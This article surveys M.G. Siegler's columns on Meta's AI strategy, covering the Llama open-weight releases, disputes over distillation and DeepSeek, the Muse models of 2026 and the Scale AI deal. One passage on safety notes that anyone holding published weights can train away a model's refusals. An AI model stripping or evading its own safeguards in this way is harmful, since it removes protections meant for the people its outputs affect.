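# M.G. Siegler on Meta's AI strategy, open Llama models and superintelligence hiring

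## Who Siegler is, and where Meta's AI stood in mid-2025

M.G. Siegler is a technology writer and investor who publishes Spyglass, a blog, column and newsletter. Since 2024 he has written repeatedly about the artificial intelligence (AI) strategy of Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and about Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Meta and controls it through his voting shares. During this period Meta gave away its Llama language models, fell behind its competitors, and in mid-2025 started again with new people, many of them hired away from rivals with offers of very high pay. It has been releasing its new models, the Muse family, since April 2026. Siegler has commented on most of these steps as they happened, with cautious interest in 2024 and considerable scorn by the summer of 2025.

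Siegler has worked in the technology industry as both a reporter and an investor. According to *M.G. Siegler*, a short biography from Google's venture capital arm, GV, he has worked around startups since 2005, first as a web developer and then as a journalist. He was 29 and writing for the technology site TechCrunch when Primack (2011) interviewed him for *Q&A with MG Siegler* about his move to CrunchFund, the investment firm of his former TechCrunch boss Mike Arrington. 9to5Google reported that he joined Google Ventures (now GV) about a year and a half later as a general partner for early-stage investments. A copy of his Wikipedia entry, *M. G. Siegler*, dates his time there from May 2013 to June 2024. If those dates are right, he still worked for GV when he opened his site Spyglass on 22 January 2024 with the post *In From the Cold* (2024), where he called himself "a writer who invests,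 rather than an investor who writes". He had published 665 posts by the site's first anniversary, according to his post *One Year Undercover*.

Google competes with Meta in AI models, so those years could affect his judgment of Meta. In *Nearly Afar*, Siegler admits to "a myriad of financial conflicts" from his investing and to disclosing them only sporadically. His record on Google is mixed. In *Google Lost a Search Antitrust Case. Will Gemini Take the Blame?* he came close to Google's own defence, arguing that market forces, above all AI, were already attacking the search business at the centre of the case. Yet in his newsletter *Inklings #024* (2026) he mocked Google's stated quarterly profit of $112.2 billion as mostly paper gains and put the real figure nearer $30 billion. He also has a past tie to Meta, which bought CTRL-Labs, a startup he had backed. His columns on Meta do not read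 as advocacy for Google, and when he compares Meta's models with the best, he usually means those of OpenAI and Anthropic. His patchy disclosure is a more serious problem, because a reader of any one column cannot tell what he stands to gain from it.

### How he argues

Siegler does little reporting of his own. He takes no company briefings because he thinks frequent talk with a firm pulls a writer towards its interests. A typical column quotes several paragraphs from *The New York Times*, Bloomberg or another outlet and comments between them. Much of that material comes from anonymous insiders, and he considers their possible motives. When two outlets reported in July 2025 that Meta was debating a retreat from open models, he suggested that one faction inside the company might be leaking to sway the decision.

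He mostly adds inferences about motive. In *Meta's $10B+ AI Reset*, from June 2025, he wrote that to judge Meta's boasts about its AI, "you just need to watch what Meta is actually doing". Meta was rebuilding its AI effort from the ground up, which companies do not usually do when their technology is winning. The argument is fair, and it can show that Zuckerberg was dissatisfied, but not what had gone wrong.

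He pays equal attention to what is left unsaid. At the end of that month, Zuckerberg announced in a staff memo that all of Meta's AI teams would be gathered into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). In *Zuck's Eleven*, Siegler listed what the memo left out: the phrase "open source", Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and Daniel Gross, an investor and startup chief whom Meta was reportedly hiring. He suggested that Gross either had not yet signed or had been talked out of it. Bloomberg reported within days that Gross was joining, which fits the first explanation. This is about as well as the method can work, since Siegler found a real omission worth asking about but could not tell from the memo alone which explanation was true.

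He also tends to reason from earlier episodes in technology, very often from Apple's history. Zuckerberg's hand-picked recruits, with desks near his own, reminded him of the small Macintosh team that Steve Jobs ran inside Apple in the early 1980s, whose members liked to think of themselves as pirates. The comparison is flattering to Meta, but he uses it more to ask whether the recruits can ship a product comparable to the Mac than to predict that they will.

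Some of Siegler's writing is behind a paywall. Full access costs $10 a month or $100 a year, according to Spyglass' *About* page. Without it, a reader gets only the opening paragraphs of four relevant columns: *Why Buy the Llama When You Can Get the Model For Free?*, *Can Meta Buy the Future of AI?*, *Meta Bought a Headache* and *Maybe You Can't Just Throw Money at AI*. Siegler answers the second title with "No." in the subtitle, but most of his reasoning is available only to subscribers. His main attack on the Llama strategy, "Meta's Open Source AI Mistake", is easier to follow because he quotes it at length in the free *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*.

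### Open weights and open source

That last column has a phrase that recurs throughout his writing on Meta: "open source" (read: open weight). A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. When a company publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it, adapt it to a special purpose, and keep using it whatever the company does next. Open source is a stricter standard from ordinary software, where users receive everything they need to study and rebuild a program and may use it as they like. A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and outsiders can use it only through an app or a paid interface.

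Llama met only the weaker standard. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, reported that Meta kept Llama 2's training data secret and restricted the model's use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a clause aimed at Meta's largest competitors. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the term "open source", accused Meta of "polluting" it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, replied that nobody owns the term and likened the critics to people who insist only vinyl counts as good music.

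The distinction between "open source" and "open weight" has practical consequences. As Siegler pointed out in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash* in August 2026, nobody outside the company that trained an open-weight model knows exactly what went into it, which matters a good deal to an American firm considering a Chinese model. He still uses "open source" in the titles of his columns and often in their text, followed by the correction in brackets.

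### Llama from 2023 to the spring of 2025

Meta was open with its AI research well before Llama. When Zuckerberg hired LeCun in 2013 to run a new research laboratory, LeCun first asked, according to Goldman, whether the company would publish its work, and was told yes. The laboratory's PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks, came to be used throughout the field. In November 2022 the same researchers released Galactica, an openly available model trained on scientific texts. It made up research papers and produced offensive answers, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days of criticism, twelve days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

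Meta released the first Llama cautiously in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for access, and Meta offered no commercial licence. About a week later a copy appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted it, and two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg about the risk of fraud and malware. But developers were eager to use the model and wrote directly to Zuckerberg and LeCun. Meta's leaders argued about the next release in weekly calls. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of the research laboratory, wanted to open it. Other executives worried about legal liability and about how Meta could later charge for something it had given away. Zuckerberg decided to open it, and on 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use.

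In *Meta's Complicated AI Context*, of 28 August 2026, Siegler argues that openness became the strategy "retroactively". In his account, Meta shared the weights with selected researchers, somebody leaked them, the predicted catastrophe did not happen, and Meta then made the accidental openness its policy. Goldman's reporting supports him on the commercial side, since the debate over a free licence for everyone followed the leak and drew on the demand it had revealed. The reporting gives less support to the idea that Meta came to openness itself by accident. The restricted release of the first Llama was a retreat from Meta's earlier, more open practice, prompted by the Galactica affair, and the people who pressed for an open Llama 2 had favoured openness for a decade. Siegler partly concedes this when he adds that Meta's success with PyTorch must have guided the choice.

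Llama 3, which Meta released in stages in April and July 2024, was the high point. The largest version matched or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. By November 2024, developers had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that over 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. Zuckerberg predicted that Llama would become an industry standard, as the free operating system Linux had.

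Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model. Earlier Llamas were "dense", meaning the whole network works on every piece of text. R1 was a "mixture of experts", which saves computing power by dividing the network into many parts and running only a few of them at a time. In *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, Siegler discussed press reports that R1 had surprised Meta and that its executives chose the same design for Llama 4 over the objections of some staff. Meta released two smaller versions of Llama 4 in April 2025 and promised a much larger one, Behemoth, for later. Developers who had hoped for an improved Llama 3 were disappointed, and the new models did not clearly beat their Chinese competitors. Siegler wrote that people had wanted a better Apple II and Meta gave them the Lisa, Apple's costly failure of 1983.

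His diagnosis has shifted a little since. In the 2025 column, as its title implies, he treats the switch of design as the error, while in the August 2026 column he describes Meta as "outflanked" by competitors who already used mixtures of experts. Both can be true if Meta changed course late and in a hurry. In the later column he also calls "the gaming of leaderboards", meaning the public rankings of models by test results or user votes, a symptom of Llama 4's trouble and not the cause. He gives no evidence there for the charge, but it affected his view of Meta's figures for a long time afterwards. He also remarked in August 2026 that nobody outside Meta ever saw Behemoth.

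By the middle of 2025, Meta had an assistant with more than a billion monthly users but no frontier model (one among the most capable in existence). Siegler gave the user count little weight, since Meta had put the assistant inside apps that billions of people already opened. Zuckerberg came close to conceding that the models were behind in his memo, where he promised research on a new generation that would "get to the frontier in the next year or so". Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, an industry analysis from that July, also judged that Meta was falling behind the leading laboratories, and named the loss of its open-weight lead to DeepSeek as the real shock. Siegler thought Llama's openness might have caused some of the damage.

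### Why the spending was hard to justify

Catching up would be expensive, and Meta was already spending heavily. It forecast capital expenditure of up to $40 billion for 2024 and a significant rise after that. *Riding Llamas and Wakeboards*, which Siegler wrote in July 2024, discusses an interview in which Zuckerberg said the Llama 3 models had taken hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power to train and later ones would take billions.

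Microsoft, Google and Amazon could easily defend such sums because they rent out computing through their cloud businesses, so new data centres bring in new sales. Meta sold neither models nor cloud services, as Siegler noted in the free part of his column on buying the Llama. In *Your AI Margin is Meta's Opportunity* he put advertising at "something like 98%" of its revenue, though he cites no accounts for the figure. Meta instead offered investors indirect benefits. Outside developers would improve Llama and lower its running costs, and a good free model would force competitors to cut their prices. Siegler granted that this made sense on paper. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, was more sceptical, and told Goldman that giving Llama away was difficult to justify in purely economic terms.

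Stratechery, a newsletter that Siegler names as a model for his own, took the opposite view in 2024. Its article *Meta's AI Abundance* argued that advertising made Meta the company best placed to profit from AI in the short term. Advertisers on Meta's apps could already name the result they wanted, such as an app installation, and leave the rest to Meta's software, so any improvement in that software would bring in revenue without a new product to sell. This is a good answer to the claim that Meta had no way to earn back its AI spending. It explains Llama less well, because better advertising does not obviously require a general-purpose model at the frontier, let alone one that competitors can download for free.

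### Calendar, June 2025 to November 2026

- 13 June 2025: Fortune (2025) reports that Meta will hold 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and that its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, is leaving for Meta.
- 30 June 2025: Zuckerberg announces MSL, with Wang at its head.
- Mid-July 2025: *The New York Times* reports that MSL's leaders have discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model.
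- 30 July 2025: Zuckerberg publishes the letter that Siegler dissects in *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*.
- 8 April 2026: Meta presents the first MSL model, a closed one, in *Introducing Muse Spark*.
- 7 July 2026: Meta adds image and video models in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*.
- 9 July 2026: Meta opens a paid interface for developers alongside a new closed model, in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*.
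- 5 August 2026: Meta launches Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights, by the dating of Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*.
- 10 August 2026: Meta releases the open-weight Muse Glimmer, together with an essay by Zuckerberg on which Fortune (2026) reports.
- 2 September 2026: Meta updates its main model in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).
- 8 September 2026: Meta launches the Muse agent, a personal assistant app, the subject of Combs (2026), *What is Meta's Muse AI agent?*
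- 12 October 2026: Meta releases Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in *Muse Wonder* (2026).
- 15 October 2026: Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: Meta introduces Muse Ember, in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

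## His argument that releasing Llama openly was a mistake

*Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, a letter Zuckerberg published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, gives his reasons for releasing Llama openly. It begins with Unix, an operating system that large computer companies once sold in their own closed versions. Linux, which anyone could modify, overtook those versions as more developers worked on it. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025.

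He argued that open weights gave developers control, including the freedom to keep confidential material on their own machines. They could also run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the cost of a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Zuckerberg thought Apple's rules for iPhone apps had taxed Meta and blocked products it wanted to build, and he did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He also thought Llama would last only if many others built tools around it. He argued that releasing it would not help competitors much, because the field was so competitive that no single model would give its owner a large lead for long. Meta made its money from advertising, so giving a model away would not reduce its sales. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. Much of this argument holds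 even if Llama is only the third-best model in the world, since a company that wants independence from suppliers needs a good model more than it needs the best one.

Siegler later called the letter a good statement of Meta's position. But in July 2024 he warned that Zuckerberg would look hypocritical if he pushed "open vs. closed" too far. Google had made the same argument for Android against the iPhone, and the reality turned out to be more complicated. Siegler asked what would happen if Meta had to change its mind about Llama.

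### The argument of 2025

A year later he thought Meta should change its mind. He made the case in "Meta's Open Source AI Mistake" and added to it in other columns. It has four premises:

1. Outside developers did not carry Llama to the front, as Zuckerberg had said they would.
2. Meta paid for the training, while companies that used Llama free declined to share the cost.
3. Rivals could learn from Llama and build better models.
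4. Openness did not bring Meta the people it needed.

Siegler expected Meta to eventually keep its most advanced models closed and release older and smaller ones selectively, as Google did and OpenAI was about to do. He also cited Anthropic as an example, though it had released no open-weight language model. In mid-July he added that going closed would "perhaps" be the right move.

Siegler compared the Llama strategy with Facebook's early bet on HTML5, a web technology that let one version of an app run on every phone. The resulting apps were slow. Facebook rewrote its iPhone app in 2012, and Zuckerberg called the bet the company's biggest mistake. Siegler wrote that in both cases the company thought it was getting ahead of an inevitable curve, but "the turn never happened." The comparison is weaker than it looks because HTML5 made the product itself worse, whereas a language model works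 just as well after its maker publishes the weights. Any harm to Meta had to come indirectly, through what other people did with the weights. Siegler also acknowledged that the turn might still come for open models, in which case Meta's mistake was being early.

### Outside help, free riders and staff

Siegler's best-supported premise is that outside developers failed to lift Llama to the top. Many people had expected a lot from them. In a 2023 memo that Siegler found in a Fast Company article, the Google engineer Luke Sernau wrote that the Llama leak had won Meta "an entire planet's worth of free labor". But by the spring of 2025, Llama 4 was struggling against Chinese models.

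The difference between open source and open weights helps to explain why. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can send in the fix, and the next version will contain it. When a law firm adapts Llama to contracts, training changes many of the model's weights at once, and Meta cannot simply add those changes to its next model, which it trains afresh on its own data. Outsiders did improve the software for running models, and Meta could use that. But people mostly cannot improve a trained model piece by piece, as they could PyTorch and the data-centre designs, Zuckerberg's main precedents. So the premise is true, but it shows only that openness brought Meta less than Zuckerberg had promised.

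The complaint about free riders has a similar limit. Meta had asked its partners to help pay for Llama and, by Siegler's account, none agreed. He asked why anyone would "pay for the llama when you get the model for free". But Meta needed to train a model for its own assistant anyway, and a company that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers adds nothing to Meta's costs. Meta lost only income it might have earned, and it had no cloud business at the time through which to earn it, as Siegler noted in a footnote in August 2026.

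A company can also charge large users for a model instead of closing it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described how the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Meta has since put its own revenue limit in the licence for Muse Spark Open. Free-riding is therefore an objection to giving everyone a free licence, and a company can publish weights without doing that.

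Siegler's evidence about staff departures counts against his argument. He argued that Llama 4 was a mess partly because many of the people who started the project had left, and he noted that many of them went to Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models. Openness can hardly have been what drove them out. His claim that openness did not make up for whatever did is better supported.

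### Distillation and DeepSeek

The premise about rivals depends on distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model's answers to a large number of questions. Having the teacher's weights makes this easier. The developer can see what probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, which is more informative than the finished answer, and nobody can cut off access. But the written answers are often enough, and anyone can buy those from a closed model. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, though neither publishes its best models' weights. Siegler conceded something like this in April 2026, when he wrote in *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models* that some Chinese developers may have distilled OpenAI's closed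 models as well as Llama.

Siegler was wrong to say that Meta "clearly failed to anticipate" distillation. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg said developers needed the freedom to distil their own models, and he recommended the largest Llama 3.1 model for doing so. He may not have foreseen that a competitor would get ahead of Meta.

Siegler first wrote that DeepSeek "may have" distilled Llama, but by the end of July 2025, in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, he stated that DeepSeek's R1 "was largely distilled from Llama!" According to DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model it had trained itself, and improved its reasoning mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. DeepSeek then distilled R1 into several smaller models, some from Meta's Llama family and some from Alibaba's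 Qwen family, by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 training examples produced using R1. Siegler's mistake may have come from the name of one of the resulting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is easy to misread.

DeepSeek did borrow from Meta, acknowledging in its first language-model paper, *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), that its design largely followed Llama's. But a rival can copy a design from a published research paper, and Meta had published such papers for a decade, so keeping the weights private would not have prevented the copying. Siegler's wording in August 2026, that distillation works well, "perhaps especially" when the teacher has open weights, is much easier to defend.

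### What went wrong with Llama 4

If DeepSeek did not beat Meta with Meta's own model, its mixture-of-experts design explains much of its success. In this design, a component called a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to the few "experts", or parts of the network, that score highest for it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, though the computer must still hold them all in memory. The largest Llama 3.1 model was dense, meaning it used all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, about eleven times as many. Meta has since adopted the same approach on a larger scale in Muse Spark Open, which it says has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time.

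Google researchers published on very large mixtures of experts in 2021, and Mistral released one in 2023, so Meta could have switched to that design earlier whether or not it gave Llama away.

Patel and colleagues traced the failure of Behemoth to particular engineering decisions, all of which a closed laboratory could also have made. To save memory, Meta had the model process long texts in blocks, which made it worse at following anything that crossed from one block to the next. Meta also changed how it assigned tokens to experts partway through training. It switched to data from its own web crawler as well, and had trouble cleaning that data.

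Openness may still have done Meta some harm in a way that Siegler's sources mention but he does not develop. The press reports quoted in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake* describe dense models as generally simpler for outside developers to adapt. Because Meta had built its strategy around those developers, moving away from dense models was bound to annoy some of its most loyal users, even though the change made sense for running costs. A company with a closed model would not have had that problem.

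Siegler never quite claimed that openness caused Llama's failure. In his original 2025 column he wrote that it "doesn't seem fair to blame open source", though he thought openness had not helped and might have hurt. By August 2026 he was writing that "it was easy to blame 'open'" when the real problem was competitors' mixture-of-experts models. This leaves the fairly modest argument that openness gave Meta less than Zuckerberg had promised, and that Meta gave up income it might have had.

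### Safety as a reason to close

Meta publicly cited safety as its reason for holding models back. On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a short essay that also served as a pitch to recruits. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was in sight. He said others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, while Meta would give everyone a personal version to use for their own ends. He added that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

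Siegler wrote "Bye bye open source" beneath that passage. He took it to mean that Meta would no longer release its most advanced work, and he found it strange that safety had not mattered earlier, when much of the industry was alarmed about Llama. His prediction was good, but his jibe about safety is a little unfair. Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta might withhold a model if its abilities changed in kind and releasing it seemed irresponsible. He also discussed safety at length in his 2024 letter, but thought it favoured openness because more people could inspect an open model, large institutions could use it to hold off smaller attackers, and hostile states would probably steal closed weights anyway.

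The case against open weights at the frontier is serious. Once a company has published a model, it cannot recall it, see what people are doing with it, or cut off someone who is planning an attack. Anyone with the weights can also train away the model's refusals. The danger grows with the model's abilities, so someone could consistently support releasing Llama 2 and oppose releasing a much stronger model three years later.

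The dispute intensified in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who had described Llama's dominance to Goldman, summarised in *Interconnects* the fear that somebody would publish the weights of an equally capable model before the world had secured its computer systems, and that many groups could then attack them (Lambert, 2026). He thought this combined too many unknowns and that restrictions might leave defenders worse prepared. Latent Space reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, made a similar argument that summer, saying that attackers already had strong AI, so defenders needed open models as well as closed ones. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained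 that self-interest on all sides was keeping the debate shallow.

Siegler is usually suspicious of motives, but he is fairer to Anthropic. In *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, he reported that the company accepted open models to some extent but worried about what would happen if frontier models were open too. He wrote that many people thought Anthropic was protecting its business, while others thought that the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably believed what they said. He took a similar view of the whole industry in April 2026, when he called safety an "undoubtedly at least partially legitimate" reason that also happened to let companies keep their main work closed.

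That is about right for Meta, though the commercial part looks larger. The Next Web (2026) gave what it called the more candid reading of Meta's decision to close its first Muse model in April, which was that a company trying to catch up does not want to share its technical advances with rivals. Four months later, Meta promised to publish the weights of a newer version of the same model. If the April model had been too dangerous to release, its successor should have been at least as worrying. Safety can still explain some of the delay, because Meta gave the open version extra safety training before releasing it.

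### Closed, then partly open again

Meta never formally gave up on open models. When it launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open ones, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported. An earlier report had said that Meta would "eventually" open some versions, and Siegler was sceptical of that word. In July Meta kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed too and began charging developers for it. Siegler was struck by how casually Zuckerberg dropped his old position in a Bloomberg interview, in which he also criticised Anthropic for keeping its best model to itself.

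Two weeks later Meta was publicly defending open weights. NVIDIA's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July, lists Meta among the signatories. Willison counted 235 companies and read the letter as an attempt to head off US government limits on open-weight models. The letter, as published by Microsoft (2026), also defends distillation as a widely used and valuable technique, and treats unlawful extraction from closed models as a separate problem. Meta's signature seems at odds with the idea that distillation had been its undoing.

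Muse Spark 1.2, released on 5 August, was still closed. Five days later Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, under a standard licence that Willison much preferred to the old Llama terms. Zuckerberg published an essay of about 6,500 words alongside it, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) took this as a jab at OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg also gave the national argument new emphasis. In the passages quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, he wrote that the US and its allies should lead in open models, that American laboratories faced extra restrictions on training data, and that Washington should ease those restrictions instead of blocking foreign models.

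Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. "Patience" points out that Alexandr Wang, the head of MSL, had promised only "a version" of it.

Siegler now wrote that leaving openness "actually may have been a mistake", a year after using the same word for embracing it. He explained that conditions had changed. Chinese open-weight models were close enough to the frontier, and cheap enough, for American companies worried about their AI bills to consider them, and those companies could run them on American clouds. The rankings of the time support him. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* placed Moonshot's model third in the world in July 2026, behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also ranked another Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, above Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Meta was therefore withholding the weights of a model when developers could download better ones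 for free.

The change was less sudden than talk of a "Kimi K3 moment" implies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* puts the model exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models trailed the best closed models by about four months, a gap that had held steady through the first half of 2026. A steady gap is still compatible with Siegler's explanation, because as all models improve, one that is four months behind becomes good enough for more kinds of work.

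Changed conditions do not fully reconcile his two judgments, though. If free riders and distillation were good reasons to close Llama in 2025, both were still present in 2026, and he does not say why they should now matter less to Meta. He suggests that distillation may spur innovation in the sector, but that would not obviously benefit Meta. His forecast is more convincing than his diagnosis, because a company that keeps its best model closed and opens an older one can compete with the Chinese laboratories for developers and still have something to sell.

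Meta did roughly that on 15 October, when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. This was more than nine weeks after the promise, and Meta had already moved its own services to newer models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2, and Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, also judged it to be that version with extra safety training. He called it the strongest American open model by some margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones.

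The licence suggests that Meta took two of Siegler's old complaints seriously. Lambert says companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy the model in products. He says the terms also cover the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether anyone can safely use them to train another model. He expects many developers to ignore the restrictions, but thinks they are a needless risk for a company trying to win users back. Meta may not have held its American lead for long. In the preview of a 3 December column, Siegler wrote that Amazon had taken the lead in "open" models with one called Ergo.

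In August he also guessed that if a coming Meta model codenamed Watermelon matched frontier models, Meta would keep its weights private and use it to distil a different Muse model for open release. On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models so far, and offered them only through its paid developer interface and its coding tool, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. Whether either of them is Watermelon remains unconfirmed. If one is, Siegler was right that Meta would keep it closed, but the open model that followed three days later was a retrained Spark 1.2, and no one has shown that it was distilled from Wonder.

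## The Scale AI deal and the pay offers to researchers

Llama 4's poor reception convinced Zuckerberg that Meta needed different people, and in 2025 he tried to hire them quickly. Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, approached at least three other startups, bought a stake in an investment fund to hire its two managers, and offered some researchers more than most chief executives earn. Siegler, who wrote about these moves within days, was astonished by the prices and even more by the refusals.

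### How a hackquisition works

Siegler coined the word "hackquisition" in *Behold*, a 2024 column about Amazon's deal with Adept, a startup that built software agents for office work. In a hackquisition, a large company hires a startup's founders and selected staff, and pays the startup for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, which the startup can still license to others. Investors usually receive much of the money. The remaining employees carry on under a new chief executive, who in Adept's case was the former head of engineering.

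According to Siegler, companies use this arrangement to avoid a merger review. US companies must report large purchases of shares or assets to the antitrust agencies and wait before completing them. Hiring people is not a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence generally isn't one either, so the companies can complete these deals almost immediately. Siegler described the startup left behind as "a place to pick up the phone if the government calls." Regulators can still investigate. By August 2024 they were looking at Microsoft's and Amazon's deals, but the staff had already moved.

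Investors in Character.ai, a chatbot startup, would get about $88 a share from its deal with Google that month, according to a report Siegler quoted in *The Excuses Change, the Hackquisitions Remain the Same*. That was roughly two and a half times the price in a 2023 funding round that valued the company at $1 billion, which implies a value of about $2.5 billion for the whole company. Google paid $2.7 billion, so the "licence" cost about as much as an outright purchase. Employees who stayed would get the same $88 a share for stock options that vested, or became fully theirs, by the end of July 2026. They had no guaranteed payout after that.

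The prices of the first three deals below come from Siegler's *About Those "Hackquisitions"*, published in June 2026. The Scale terms come from O'Brien (2025), *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*.

| Deal | Price | What the buyer got | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Non-exclusive licence | Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of about 70 staff |
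| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | $330 million | Non-exclusive licence to models, agent software and some datasets | All five co-founders and a few others |
| Google and Character.ai, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive licence | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and some staff |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49% of the company | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and a small group of staff |

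Siegler ended his column on the Character.ai deal by betting that Meta would make the next one. Amazon made a smaller deal first, for the robotics startup Covariant, but ten months later Meta made the largest yet, with Scale AI.

### What Meta got from Scale

Scale supplies human labor for training AI. It started in 2016 by hiring people to mark pedestrians in street photographs for self-driving cars. Later its workers helped refine language models in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text from the web. Its customers included Meta, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

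Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Droege, became interim chief executive. Siegler thought Meta chose the 49% figure deliberately. He had earlier said the same of Microsoft's claim to 49% of OpenAI's eventual profits, which he described as stopping just short of an obvious acquisition. Staying below half lowers the risk of a legal challenge but does not remove it, because US merger law also covers minority stakes.

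Siegler changed his mind about what to call the deal. On 10 June 2025, he thought it differed from the earlier deals because Scale was a substantial business that would keep going. He also assumed Meta's money would help run Scale, until he saw a report that the money would go to Scale's shareholders. Three days later, in *Hackquisitions & Hackquihires*, he decided this deal deserved the name "hackquisition" more than the earlier ones did. Those had mostly been about hiring people, so he renamed many of them "hackquihires".

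In the same column he ranked Wang first among the things Meta was paying for, followed by some of Wang's best staff and then the stake. He put relevance in the future of AI above all three. His reading is an inference, but Meta's other approaches support it. According to Spyglass' *No Deal is Safe as Meta Furiously Goes After Superintelligence*, Meta had also tried to acquire Safe Superintelligence, a research startup without a product, and had approached Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. The three businesses had little in common apart from prominent founders.

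Meta received Scale AI shares for its $14.3 billion, so the cost of hiring Wang and his colleagues was whatever Meta overpaid for the shares, plus their new pay.

Siegler also wondered what sort of talent Meta was getting from a company that did not build language models. The question was fair, since the man who would run Meta's AI came from that company. One answer is that Scale had worked for almost every leading laboratory, as Zuckerberg stressed in his memo, so its managers had an unusually wide view of how the industry trained its models, though they had not built such models themselves. Meta partly made up for that in late July, when Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a researcher from OpenAI, as the new division's chief scientist.

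Scale's knowledge of its customers also threatened its business. The Information wrote that some customers might fear Scale would pass their post-training methods to Meta, and that Scale's competitors, such as Turing and Invisible, could benefit. Scale's investors were unsure what would happen to the company. Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset* reported that Scale expected Google and OpenAI to stop using its services, and that Meta had agreed to spend much more with Scale.

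Reports soon followed that both customers were backing away, although OpenAI had first indicated that it would stay. Scale responded by publicly promising that Meta would not get other customers' data, in a post that Siegler thought read like crisis management. Every customer that left also reduced the value of the shares Meta had just bought.

### The eleven recruits

Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June 2025, which Fortune printed in full, named eleven recruits besides Wang and Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub who would lead AI products and applied research. Siegler correctly counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice-AI startup. He added that the list left out three OpenAI researchers whose moves were already known, bringing the total from OpenAI to ten.

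Zuckerberg did not mention LeCun or use the phrase "open source" in the memo. Siegler found LeCun's omission strange, given that Meta had just hired a chief AI officer. Zuckerberg mentioned LeCun's laboratory, FAIR, only in a list of the teams that would join MSL.

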